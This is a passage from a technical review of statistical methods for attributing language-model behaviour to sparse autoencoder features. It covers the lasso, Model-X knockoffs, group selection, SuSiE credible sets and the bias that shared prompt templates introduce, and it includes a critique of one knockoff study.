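The gains on real data were tiny. On house prices, ARL added five variables to the lasso's 54 and reduced the normalised error from 0.3575 to 0.3571. On a breast cancer dataset, the best version of ARL was 98.83% accurate, compared with 98.25% for the best existing method, a difference of one tumour in a test set of 171.

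Liu and Zhang acknowledge that ARL is sensitive to its settings, needs enough data to fill every subset, and requires much more computation for large groups, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially. They put the practical limit at about 12 to 15 candidates per group. Some SAE dictionaries contain much larger families of near-copies. The principle behind ARL is still useful for attribution, because researchers can use it to search existing prompts for ones on which two correlated features behave differently.

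### A dependence graph of SAE features

The lasso can also map how SAE features relate to one another. *Nodewise* regression uses the lasso to predict each feature from all the others. A link between two features means that each helps predict the other even when the rest are available, so it approximates conditional association.

A proof-of-concept experiment in 2026 applied this to an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The experimenter sampled activations on random web text, used ordinary correlations to shortlist possible neighbours for each feature, ran the lasso on the shortlist, and kept only links that appeared in both directions. The experimenter did this for 30 resamples, each with a matched control that shuffled every feature's activations separately to destroy any real dependence.

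| Minimum number of resamples containing the link | Links found | Links expected by chance | Estimated share of false links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | Under 0.01% |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

When all 30 resamples are pooled, chance alone would produce nearly as many links as the experimenter found at least once. The share of false links looks higher in the pool than in any single run because each resample adds its own false links, while the real ones tend to recur. The counts imply that roughly half of the links in an average resample were false. Requiring a link to appear in at least two resamples removed most of the false ones. The 302 links present in every resample joined 227 features. Some of these features formed small grammatical groups, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be",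 and "has been" with the words that follow it. Many of the smallest clusters seemed to be duplicated features with similar decoder directions. Across all the stable links, though, link strength was only weakly related to decoder similarity.

The experimenter cautions that SAE activations do not follow the normal distribution that an exact conditional-dependence graph requires. The experimenter also cautions that the result depends on the initial shortlist and on several untuned settings. Each resample had only one shuffled control. All the resamples came from the same dataset, so a link can be stable without reflecting how the model works.

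The shuffled controls also show only how many links the lasso would find among unrelated features, not how many real links are indirect. If two features are associated only through a third, and the lasso links them because the irrepresentable condition fails, shuffling removes that association too, so the link counts as genuine. The lasso can also select different near-copies in different subsamples, so a feature linked to a family of five near-copies may have no stable link to any one of them.

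The graph contains no behaviour score, so it shows dependence between features, not the causes of the model's behaviour. It could help a researcher define clusters for counting votes or choose sets of features to ablate together.

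## Knockoffs and the control of false discoveries

A *knockoff* is an artificial counterpart to a feature. Unlike a shuffled copy, it keeps the feature's correlations with the other features. Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 for linear models with at least as many observations as variables. In *Panning for Gold* (2016), Candès, Fan and colleagues extended the method to any number of variables and any relationship between the variables and the outcome. They called this version *Model-X knockoffs* because it requires a model of the variables (X) but not of the outcome.

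### The false discovery rate and the null hypothesis

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false selections among all selections:

FDR = E[false selections / all selections]

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the proportion of false selections in a list, averaged over repeated datasets and counting an empty list as zero. An FDR of 10% therefore does not guarantee that at most 10% of a particular list is false. For example, a method has an FDR of 10% if it makes no false selections in nine studies out of ten and only false ones in the tenth.

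Candès and colleagues call a candidate *null* if it has no conditional association with the behaviour. Selecting a null candidate is a false discovery. In the refusal example, the feature for dangerous how-to questions is null, but selecting it would count as a real discovery in a test of marginal association. Such a test can also miss features that do affect the behaviour. If a behaviour occurs when exactly one of two independent features is on, and each is on half the time, neither feature alone is associated with the behaviour, but together they determine it.

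Under this definition, if *a* and *b* always match, both are null, even if *a* is the only driver. A method that controls the FDR perfectly should then leave *a* off its list. A feature can also become null in this way when several other features jointly determine it. Candès and colleagues give the example of *x*₃ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, with an outcome that depends on *x*₁ + *x*₂. Any two of the three variables predict the outcome equally well, so all three are null. Adding a little independent noise to *x*₃ makes *x*₁ and *x*₂ non-null and leaves *x*₃ null. The definition can therefore distinguish a driver from a near-copy, but not from an exact copy.

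### How Model-X knockoffs work

A valid set of knockoffs has two properties:

- **Exchangeability.** Swapping any features with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
- **No extra information.** The knockoffs are independent of the behaviour once the original features are known. This holds automatically if the researcher generates them without using the behaviour scores.

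In the refusal example, exchangeability gives the non-driver's knockoff the same 0.6 correlation with each real driver as the non-driver has. If the lasso uses a stand-in for the drivers, it is therefore equally likely to select the non-driver or its knockoff. A shuffled copy would have no correlation with the drivers, so the lasso would almost always select the non-driver instead, and the non-driver would look like a discovery.

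The researcher next scores all the features and knockoffs together, for example with one lasso regression on twice the usual number of columns. The statistic for feature *j* compares the two coefficients:

*W*ⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

Here βⱼ is the feature's coefficient and β̃ⱼ is its knockoff's. The method also allows other importance scores, such as those from a random forest, as long as swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of *W*ⱼ.

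For a null feature, *W*ⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative, because swapping the feature with its knockoff changes *W*ⱼ to −*W*ⱼ but leaves the distribution of the whole dataset unchanged. The distribution stays the same because the behaviour does not depend on a null feature once the others are known, and it never depends on the knockoff. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of different null features are also independent, given the sizes of the statistics. A feature that does drive the behaviour should usually score higher than its knockoff, which makes its *W* positive.

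The negative statistics therefore provide an estimate of the number of false selections. If 11 statistics lie at or below −0.2, about 11 null features, or fewer, should lie at or above 0.2. The *knockoff+* rule selects every feature with *W*ⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest positive *t* among the sizes of the statistics that satisfies

(1 + number of *W*ⱼ ≤ −*t*) / (number of *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

With valid knockoffs, the rule keeps the FDR at or below the target *q* for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the behaviour. Without the added 1, it controls only a slightly modified version of the FDR.

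The added 1 also sets a minimum length for the list. At *q* = 0.1, a list of nine features fails the threshold even if no statistic is negative, because 1/9 is more than 0.1. The rule therefore returns at least ten features or none, so it is a poor choice for a behaviour that depends on only three features.

### How near-copies reduce power

*Power* is the share of real drivers that a method finds. A knockoff nearly identical to its original satisfies both properties, but *W* is then close to zero, so the method has almost no power.

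If the features follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with covariance matrix Σ and mean zero, Candès and colleagues show how to draw exact knockoffs:

*X̃* = *X* − *X*Σ⁻¹*S* + noise, where the noise has covariance 2*S* − *S*Σ⁻¹*S*

*S* is a diagonal matrix with one entry *s*ⱼ for each feature. If each feature has variance 1, the correlation between a feature and its knockoff is 1 − *s*ⱼ, so larger entries make the two easier to distinguish. But 2Σ − *S* must have no negative eigenvalues, which limits how large the entries can be.

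The simplest choice, the *equicorrelated* construction, sets *s* for every feature to the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For two features *a* and *b* with a correlation of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. The smaller is the variance along (*a* − *b*)/√2, the direction in which they differ. Then *s* = 0.02, and each knockoff has a correlation of 0.98 with its original. The knockoff of *a* has an even higher correlation with *b*, 0.99.

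Suppose *W* is a simple statistic based on each column's covariance with the behaviour. If *a* drives the behaviour, the expected gap between its covariance and its knockoff's is proportional to *s*, while the noise in that gap is proportional to √*s*. The number of prompts needed to detect the driver is therefore proportional to 1/*s*, so the researcher needs 50 times as many prompts with *s* = 0.02 as with *s* = 1.

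Much of this loss is unavoidable for the near-copies but avoidable for the other features. The equicorrelated construction uses one *s* for all features, so even a feature uncorrelated with either copy gets a knockoff that has a 0.98 correlation with it. One duplicate pair among 500 features therefore weakens all 500 tests. Candès and colleagues warn that with many features the smallest eigenvalue tends to be extremely small, so this construction has very low power.

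When *b* is an exact copy of *a*, the method has no power to detect *b*. The knockoff of *b* must relate to *a* exactly as *b* does. Since *b* always equals *a*, the knockoff must also equal *a*, so no importance score can distinguish *b* from its knockoff.

### Constructions that keep more power

A *semidefinite program* (SDP) can choose a separate *s*ⱼ for each feature to minimise the average correlation between features and their knockoffs. When there are many features, Candès and colleagues approximate Σ by separate blocks, solve the SDP within each block, then shrink every *s*ⱼ by a common factor until the knockoffs are valid for the full matrix. If the blocks leave out important correlations, this common factor can bring back part of the shared penalty.

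*Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (Spector and Janson, 2020) showed that SDP knockoffs, until then the standard choice, can fail badly. For the pair above, SDP knockoffs satisfy *a* + *ã* = *b* + *b̃* exactly, so *a* − *b* = *b̃* − *ã*. If the behaviour depends on *a* − *b*, the knockoffs with their signs reversed predict it just as well as the real features do, and no amount of data can distinguish the two.

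The same equation holds for any number of features that all have the same correlation of at least 0.5 with one another, so the features need not be near-copies. Spector and Janson studied this case with random effects centred on zero and an FDR target of at most 10%. As the numbers of features and observations grew, average power fell to zero for every importance score that treats the columns alike, as long as the number of observations grew more slowly than roughly the square of the number of features. Many real drivers get a large *W* with the wrong sign. These negative values also raise the estimated number of false discoveries, so the threshold rises and the method misses drivers it could otherwise have found.

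Spector and Janson address this by making each feature hard to reconstruct from the other features and all the knockoffs together. Their *minimum variance-based reconstructability* (MVR) knockoffs minimise the sum, over features, of 1 divided by the variance that remains after this reconstruction. A related version maximises the entropy of the joint distribution. In simulations with correlated features, both versions often had far more power than SDP knockoffs and were never more than slightly less powerful.

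The table shows the correlation between each feature and its knockoff under each of the three constructions. The features are the two near-copies and a third feature uncorrelated with them.

| Construction | Each near-copy | Uncorrelated feature |
|---|---|---|
| Equicorrelated | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SDP | 0.98 | 0 |
| MVR | 0.988 | 0 |

SDP and MVR both protect the third feature. MVR also removes the exact equation linking the near-copies to their knockoffs, but by making each knockoff slightly more like its original. No construction can make near-copies easy to separate, so group knockoffs test them together.

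Candès and colleagues also propose a *conditional randomisation test*, which tests one feature at a time. The researcher repeatedly redraws that feature's values from its distribution given the other features, recomputes its importance each time, and counts how often the redrawn version scores at least as high as the original. A duplicate pair cannot weaken the test of an unrelated feature, because the tests do not share an *s*. But testing 512 features with 100 redraws each takes 51,200 extra regressions, compared with a single regression for knockoffs. The usual procedure for turning the p-values into a list also lacks a strict FDR guarantee when the tests depend on one another in arbitrary ways.

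### A knockoff study of SAE features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied Model-X knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The experiment used 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, generated an equicorrelated Gaussian knockoff for each, and predicted the label from all 1,024 features and knockoffs with an L1-penalised logistic regression. With a target FDR of 10%, knockoff+ set the threshold at 0.158 and selected 129 features.

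The rule allows at most 11 statistics at or below −0.158 in this result, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 is 0.101. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The 75% figure does not follow, even if the knockoffs are valid. Knockoff+ limits false selections but does not limit how many drivers are missed, and it seems to have missed some here, judging by the study's own statistics. Of the 512 values of *W*, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Null features should produce about as many positive values as negative ones, which leaves roughly 150 positive values, give or take 20, that must come from informative features. Only 129 features were selected, and the target FDR allows about 13 of those to be false. A rejected feature may also carry much information about sentiment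 that another feature duplicates.

Enkhbayar's filter for high activation did not use the labels, so it does not bias the selection, but it changes the hypothesis. The test measures whether a feature adds information to the other 511 features that passed the filter, rather than to all 32,767 other features. A selected feature may therefore be a proxy for a driver that the filter removed. The filter also favours strongly active features, and Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant features tend to have the most near-copies by decoder direction. If some of those copies also fire together, the filter worsens the loss of power.

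A more basic limitation is that the outcome is the dataset's label rather than Pythia-70M's output. The selected features help to predict whether a human-labelled review is positive, but they may have no effect on the model's output, as with *b* in the single-input model. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method does not establish causal importance, but describes the selected features as "genuine computational patterns". To study the model's behaviour, a researcher would need to use an output as the outcome, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word, and then ablate the selected features.

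#### The Gaussian approximation

Enkhbayar writes that the guarantee does not require normality, but the method draws every knockoff from a Gaussian model. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten features with the highest *W* fired on only 5.2% of inputs. A Gaussian knockoff for such a feature is almost never exactly zero and is often negative.

This mismatch can create false discoveries. Suppose *b* is 1 whenever *a* is active and 0 otherwise, and the sentiment label depends partly on whether *a* is active and partly on how strongly. Then *b* is null, because *a* determines it. A valid knockoff of *b* would also have to be 1 exactly when *a* is active, so it would equal *b* and *W* would be zero. A Gaussian knockoff reproduces only *b*'s mean, variance and correlations. It loses the on-off pattern that helps the regression, so *b* is reliably more useful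 than its knockoff and gets a positive *W*.

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how far the FDR can rise when the model of the features is wrong. For each null feature, they compute a log-likelihood ratio that measures how easily the feature and its knockoff can be told apart, added up over all observations. For any ε ≥ 0,

FDR ≤ *q* × e^ε + P(the ratio exceeds ε for at least one null feature)

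If no ratio exceeds 0.2, a target of 10% becomes a limit of 12.2%. But an average discrepancy of only 0.001 per sentence adds up to about 4.1 over 4,096 sentences, which multiplies *q* by 60 and makes the limit meaningless. Barber and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that the actual FDR may be much lower. They also state the bound only for models that allow the same set of values as the true distribution, a condition that a Gaussian model of SAE activations does not meet.

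*Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Gaussian knockoffs control the FDR in large samples even when the features are not Gaussian. The result applies to importance scores that use only the data's means and covariances, such as simple correlations and certain regression coefficients. In a test on HIV drug resistance, where the features were categorical records of genetic mutations, the FDR stayed near or below its 20% target in almost all cases. Power ranged from 10% to 64%, depending on the drug and the score.

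These results make it plausible that Enkhbayar's actual FDR is near 10%, but they do not prove it. The coefficients of a logistic regression depend on more than means and covariances, and Fan and colleagues conjecture that scores of that kind require knockoffs that match higher moments too. The 10% is therefore an untested target. One could check it directly by keeping the real activations, simulating labels that depend on a known set of features, and counting how many selections are false.

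#### The missing value of *s*

Enkhbayar set *s* to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix, capped at 0.95, but does not report the value of *s*. The estimate adds a ridge term of 0.002 to every variance for numerical stability, so *s* could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.95. For a feature with a variance of 1, the correlation with its knockoff could then be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.996.

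Enkhbayar also centred the features without rescaling them, which can reduce power even if there are no near-copies. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the smallest variance. If the smallest variance among the 512 features is 0.01, *s* is at most 0.024 after adding the ridge term, so a feature with a variance of 1 has a correlation of about 0.98 with its knockoff. Rescaling every feature to a variance of 1 would remove this problem.

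The 129 selections suggest that *s* was not at the bottom of its range, since almost identical knockoffs should produce few discoveries. However, this inference requires valid knockoffs, because null features that score higher than poorly matched knockoffs would also lengthen the list.

#### Separation, negative statistics and accuracy

As evidence that the method worked, Enkhbayar reports that the average *W* of the selected features was 5.40 times the average size of *W* among the rejected ones. But the method selected features for having a high *W*, so some separation was inevitable. If all the *W* values were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, selecting the top 25% would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar treats a ratio of 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful result.

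Cohen's *d*, the other measure of separation, is even less informative. It is the difference between two averages divided by a typical standard deviation, and it was 1.79. The same calculation on pure noise gives about 2.7, so a large *d* is not evidence of real signal here.

Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative *W* (−0.297 to −0.445 for the bottom five) as "actively misleading" for the task. But about half of all null features with a non-zero *W* would be expected to have a negative value, and knockoff+ uses these values to estimate its errors. Real drivers can also have negative values, as Spector and Janson showed for SDP knockoffs. All of Enkhbayar's results come from one random seed. Repeating the analysis with new knockoffs would show whether the same features stay negative and whether the same 129 features stay on the list.

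The final piece of evidence is a classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, which Enkhbayar compares with 50% for random guessing. This is accuracy on the training sentences, so it includes overfitting. The paper's descriptions of the classifier also conflict. According to the main text, Enkhbayar trained it on all 512 features and their knockoffs, but a figure caption attributes the same accuracy to a classifier that uses only the 129 selected features.

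The difference matters because a larger classifier can memorise more. An ordinary linear regression fitted to 4,096 coin-flip labels would classify about 72% of its own training data correctly with 1,024 columns and about 57% with 129. Enkhbayar's L1 penalty would lower both figures, while using the same labels to choose the 129 features would raise the second. Accuracy on new sentences would show how well the features predict sentiment, but not whether the FDR is controlled.

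### Better knockoffs for SAE features

Model-X knockoffs require an accurate model of how the features vary together, and Candès and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate this model from unlabelled data. Running a language model and its SAE on millions of unlabelled sentences takes few resources compared with collecting millions of genomes, but the sentences need to come from the same distribution as those in the study.

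The harder part is choosing a model that describes which features fire together, how strongly they fire, and how often each is exactly zero. With such a model, researchers could draw exact knockoffs using the Metropolized sampler, a general method that Spector and Janson tested with their own construction. Otherwise, they could train a neural network to generate approximate knockoffs. Spector and Janson cite versions based on deep generative models and on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another cannot distinguish from real data. These generators can match more than means and covariances, but their output is still approximate, so researchers would need to test the FDR with invented labels.

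TopK SAEs present another difficulty because, if exactly *k* features are active on each token, the other features determine whether a given feature is active. It is active if only *k* − 1 of the others are, and inactive if *k* of them are. A valid knockoff must therefore be active on exactly the same tokens as its original and can differ only in strength. Whether the feature is active then provides no evidence for selecting it, even if that is what drives the behaviour. Averaging activations over a sentence or testing only part of the dictionary loosens this constraint, but with a partial dictionary, features can again be selected as proxies for omitted ones.

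## Selecting groups of features and credible sets

The lasso and knockoffs select individual features, and they fail on near-copies because the data contain little information for telling one copy from another. The same data can still give a precise estimate of the copies' combined effect. If a researcher regresses a behaviour on two features with a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the sum of their weights is about 14 times smaller than that of the difference. When the sum is clearly above zero, at least one of the weights must be non-zero. The researcher can therefore establish that a set of features contains a driver even when the data can't identify which feature it is.

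*A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four features. Features 1 and 2 are identical, features 3 and 4 are identical, and only 1 and 4 affect the outcome. Enough data can show that 1 or 2 has an effect and that 3 or 4 does too, but no amount of data can identify which feature in each pair is responsible. The elastic net selects all four features, and methods that control the false discovery rate for individual features select none. A Bayesian analysis gives each feature a probability of about 0.5 of having an effect, but those probabilities are also consistent with the effects coming from either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4.

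### Clustering before selection

The simplest way to select sets is to fix them in advance. A researcher can merge the features whose activations are most correlated on the prompts under study, and stop when no remaining pair of clusters has a correlation above a cutoff such as 0.9. Groups can also come from outside knowledge. *Multivariate Bayesian variable selection with application to multi-trait genetic fine mapping* (Canida, Ke and colleagues, 2022) describes how genetics researchers group DNA variants by function or correlation.

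The *group lasso*, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced in 2006, then selects whole clusters. It replaces the lasso penalty with

λ Σ_g √*m*_g √(Σₖ βₖ²)

where *m*_g is the number of features in cluster *g* and the inner sum covers that cluster's coefficients. This penalty pushes all of a cluster's coefficients to zero together or leaves the cluster in. For two exact copies with a total coefficient of 0.8, the square root of the inner sum is 0.8 if one copy takes everything and 0.57 if they share equally, so the group lasso splits the credit evenly. The *sparse group lasso* adds the ordinary lasso penalty, so it can also drop individual members.

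*Group knockoffs* add control of the FDR. They need to be exchangeable with the originals only when whole clusters are swapped, and they test whether a cluster adds any information about the behaviour beyond what all the features outside it provide. If either of two exact copies drives the behaviour, the pair is non-null even though each copy is null on its own. Grouping also restores power. Individual knockoffs for a pair with a correlation of 0.99 must be almost identical to the originals, but if the pair is uncorrelated with all other features, its group knockoff can be a pair independent of the original.

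The main drawback is that the method reports one discovery even when a cluster holds two separate drivers. In Canida and colleagues' motivating example, two causal variants sit in the same group, but one affects three traits and the other only two of them. Their model therefore selects groups, members within groups, and the traits that each member affects.

Reducing a cluster to a single column loses even more. Geneticists often keep only the variant with the strongest marginal association in each correlated region. Dasgupta and Staerk (2026) warn in *Prescreen, Then Subsample* that this can discard a second real signal. Averaging the members can also fail, because if two features of equal variance have effects of 1 and −1, their average is uncorrelated with their joint contribution to the behaviour.

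Wang and colleagues object that clustering also requires arbitrary decisions about which features to group and how many groups to form. *Hierarchical testing* avoids a fixed cutoff by arranging the features in a tree, testing large clusters first, and working down to the smallest ones that are still significant. But the tree restricts the possible answers. If it joins features 2 and 3 first, the method can never return "1 or 2" and has to return "1, 2 or 3".

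### The Sum of Single Effects model

Wang and colleagues' own method, the *Sum of Single Effects* model (SuSiE), forms its sets while it fits the outcome. They designed it for genetic *fine-mapping*, which narrows an association in one region of the genome down to the variants that cause it. People tend to inherit nearby variants together, so many pairs of variants have correlations above 0.99.

The building block is a regression that assumes exactly one driver. For each feature *j*, the researcher fits a regression on that feature alone and computes a *Bayes factor*, BFⱼ, which is the probability of the data if the feature has an effect divided by their probability if it has none. If every feature is equally likely to be the driver beforehand, the probability that it is feature *j* is

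αⱼ = BFⱼ / Σₖ BFₖ

The Bayes factor grows roughly in proportion to exp(*z*²/2), where *z* is the feature's coefficient divided by its standard error.

Suppose three features have correlations of 0.999 with one another, and the first is the only driver, with a *z* of 6. Without noise, the other two have a *z* of 5.994. The driver's Bayes factor is only about 4% larger than theirs, so the three probabilities are 34%, 33% and 33%. An unrelated feature with a *z* of 1 has a probability near zero.

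A *95% credible set* consists of the most probable features, added in order until their probabilities total at least 95%. The first two features total only 67%, so the set includes all three. In real data, noise could easily make one of the copies rank first. Narrowing the set to the driver alone would take about 100 times as many prompts.

The one-third probabilities express uncertainty about which feature is the driver, not shares of credit like Shapley values. For two exact copies, SuSiE would give each a probability of about one half in both the single-input model and the averaging model. A credible set should therefore be read as containing at least one driver, not exactly one.

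To allow several drivers, SuSiE writes the list of coefficients as a sum of *L* components, each with exactly one non-zero entry:

β = β⁽¹⁾ + β⁽²⁾ + … + β⁽ᴸ⁾

The fitting procedure is a cautious version of adding features one at a time:

1. Set all *L* components to zero.
2. For one component, subtract the other components' predictions from the behaviour scores.
3. Fit the single-driver regression to what is left, which gives every feature a probability for this component.
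4. Set the component to the average estimated effect, weighted by those probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each component in turn, and keep cycling until the results settle.
6. Form a credible set for each component.

Because of step 4, the procedure never has to choose a single near-copy, and the repeated cycles can correct early mistakes. In the refusal example, a non-driver has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two drivers. Its covariance with the refusal score is 1.2, compared with 1 for each driver, so a search that adds the best single feature would start with the wrong one. In a simulated genetic case of the same kind from Wang and colleagues, SuSiE's credible set after one cycle contained the non-driver and neither driver. After ten cycles, SuSiE had two credible sets, each containing a real driver, and the non-driver was in neither.

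A feature's *posterior inclusion probability* (PIP) is the probability that at least one component selects it:

PIPⱼ = 1 − (1 − α₁ⱼ)(1 − α₂ⱼ) … (1 − α_Lⱼ)

A feature with probabilities of 0.33 and 0.02 in two components has a PIP of about 0.34. Dasgupta and Staerk note that highly correlated candidates tend to have low PIPs because they share the probability. A researcher who kept only features with a PIP above 0.5 would discard all three features in the worked case, although their credible set almost certainly contains a driver.

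The researcher has to choose *L*, the number of components, and Wang and colleagues usually set it to 10. If there are fewer drivers than components, the spare components spread their probability over many unrelated features, and their credible sets can contain most of the candidates. Wang and colleagues filter out these sets by discarding any with a *purity* (the smallest absolute correlation between any two members) below 0.5. In their genetic simulations, most sets had a purity above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the exact cutoff mattered little.

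### Set sizes and secondary signals in genetics

Wang and colleagues tested SuSiE on real genotypes from 574 people, with 1,000 variants per dataset and simulated outcomes. The table compares SuSiE with hierarchical testing.

| | 1 driver | 2 drivers | 5 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers found, SuSiE | 99% | 67% | 37% |
| Drivers found, hierarchical testing | 97% | 55% | 24% |
| Sets containing a driver, SuSiE | 98% | 95% | 90% |
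| Sets containing a driver, hierarchical testing | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Median set size, SuSiE | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Median set size, hierarchical testing | 8 | 20 | 54 |

SuSiE found more drivers and narrowed them down much further, but with five drivers its 95% sets were right only 90% of the time. Both methods found a smaller share of the drivers as the number of drivers grew, partly because the simulations split the same total effect among more of them. A candidate's absence from every credible set is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

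Set sizes vary widely in practice. Wang and colleagues also looked for variants that affect *splicing*, the step in which cells cut and rejoin RNA, using data from 87 people. SuSiE produced 2,652 credible sets with a median size of seven variants; 457 sets contained one variant and 239 contained two. Most splicing measurements that had a credible set had only one, but 139 had between two and five. The additional sets provided 156 secondary signals that an analysis reporting one signal per measurement would have missed.

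Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Cox Proportional Hazards Model*, extended SuSiE to outcomes such as the age at which a disease begins. They identified 14 asthma variants in eight regions of the genome, but only six had a PIP above 50%.

Credible sets can overlap. Wang and colleagues saw this only once in thousands of genetic simulations, but *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* reports overlapping or correlated sets in real protein data. Its remedy was to try every *L* from 2 to 10 and keep the largest value for which no two sets contained correlated variants. SuSiE's rule for forming sets can also miss signals. *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) finds that using a second step to choose what to report from SuSiE's probabilities can have much higher power than that rule.

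### Applying SuSiE to SAE features

No published study appears to have used SuSiE or credible sets on SAE features, so this use of them is still a proposal. A method of this kind is needed. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that many of the SAE features it found were probably redundant, and calls for a mathematical way to tell whether a model's weights distinguish two similar feature directions. SuSiE would address only part of that problem, because it uses activations and behaviour scores, not the weights.

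SuSiE should be fast enough to use on SAE features. It took 43 seconds on a dataset with 1,000 observations and 50,000 candidates, which is about the number of features in a typical SAE dictionary. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, showed how to fit SuSiE without the individual observations, using each candidate's *z* and a table of correlations between candidates. For SAE features, that table would have to be computed from prompts like those in the study.

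SuSiE's assumptions are a bigger concern. It assumes that effects add up. In the earlier example, a behaviour occurs when exactly one of two independent features is on, and each is on half the time. SuSiE would miss both features. If the features are on less often, each is associated with the behaviour on its own and SuSiE can find both, but it will still mispredict the prompts where both are on. It can also miss additive effects that cancel. Wang and colleagues built a data series whose average shifts and soon shifts back. Adding either shift alone made the fit worse, so SuSiE found neither, although it found both when started from the right answer. Two near-copies with opposite effects on a behaviour would cause the same problem.

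SuSiE also assumes that there are few drivers. Wang and colleagues had trouble fitting it when 200 of 1,000 candidates had effects, and a broad behaviour such as flattery may well depend on hundreds of SAE features. A researcher can check this assumption by raising *L*. If new sets with high purity keep appearing, the behaviour probably has too many drivers for SuSiE.

The third assumption, that the driver is among the candidates, is the hardest to defend for SAEs. The probabilities in each component must add up to 1, so if the driver is missing, its closest stand-in is selected instead, sometimes with a probability close to 1. The driver could be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or a more specific feature may have absorbed it. If an SAE spreads one concept over several features that fire on different prompts, no single feature is the driver. Those features'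 activations are also barely correlated, so a set containing them would fail the purity filter. To see how misleading the results could be, a researcher could simulate behaviour scores from known features, remove those features from the candidates, and run SuSiE on the rest.

SAE researchers can ablate the members of a credible set, whereas geneticists cannot edit variants in their human subjects at will. A set of three features has only seven non-empty subsets, so the researcher can test them all. In the single-input model, these tests would show which feature the output depends on, while in the capped-sum model, only the joint ablation would have an effect. Credible sets could therefore make joint ablation practical by narrowing the search to a few combinations.

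### When no sum of single effects is correct

Even with several components, SuSiE predicts the behaviour by adding up effects of individual features. The theorem in *Sum-of-Parts*, mentioned earlier, identifies functions for which every explanation of that form must be wrong somewhere. The inputs are each 0 or 1 and are divided into three blocks of equal size. The function is the product of all inputs in the first two blocks plus the product of all inputs in the last two.

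An explanation assigns each input a fixed score. Its *insertion error* for a subset of the inputs is the gap between the sum of the subset's scores and the change in output when those inputs switch from 0 to 1 and the rest stay at 0. The theorem sets a lower limit on the total error over all subsets.

The smallest case is *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃. With one score per input, the lowest possible total error is 2, which scores of 0, 1 and 0 achieve. These scores predict 1 both when *x*₂ is on alone and when all three inputs are on, but the true values are 0 and 2. Scoring the groups {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₂, *x*₃} at 1 each, and counting a group only when all its members are on, gives the correct output for every subset. More generally, You and colleagues prove that a polynomial with *m* terms needs at most *m* groups for zero error, provided that the groups match the inputs multiplied together in each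 term.

The limit applies only to functions of this form. You et al. also report that the unavoidable error grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but this is a conjecture based on a curve fitted to calculations with up to 20 inputs.

Clusters based on correlated activations may be the wrong groups, because the right groups depend on how the function combines its inputs, not on how often they occur together. The capped-sum model can be written as *a* + *b* − *ab* when both inputs are 0 or 1. An exact explanation gives *a* and *b* a score of 1 each, and the pair a score of −1 to correct for double counting. Clustering would supply only the pair. Scoring the pair at 1 gives the right output when both features are on, but wrongly predicts that switching on *a* alone does nothing.

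## How shared prompt templates bias attribution

Every method described so far takes a set of prompts as given. Researchers often generate those prompts from *templates*, which are fixed sentence frames with slots to fill. The template "When [A] and [B] got a [OBJECT] at the [PLACE], [B] decided to give it to" produces thousands of name-completion prompts from a few lists of words.

Templates make it easy to control what differs between prompts, but they can cause two errors. Prompts from one template resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent prompts, and results look more certain than they are. Also, if the choice of template correlates with the behaviour, a feature that responds only to the template's wording gets credit for the behaviour. Adding more prompts from the same templates fixes neither error.

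### The design effect

Suppose a researcher estimates the average effect of ablating a feature by measuring the effect on *m* prompts from each of *k* templates. Let σ² be the variance of the effect across all prompts. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of that variance that comes from differences between templates. At ρ = 0 the template makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 every prompt from a template gives the same result.

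Differences between templates average out only over the *k* templates, while the remaining variation averages out over all *km* prompts:

Var(mean) = ρσ²/*k* + (1 − ρ)σ²/(*km*) = (σ²/*km*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The factor σ²/*km* is the variance for independent prompts. Survey statisticians call the other factor the *design effect*, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. For 1,000 prompts from 10 templates with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the data carry about as much information as 20 independent prompts. The true standard error is about seven times what the usual formula gives.

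| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
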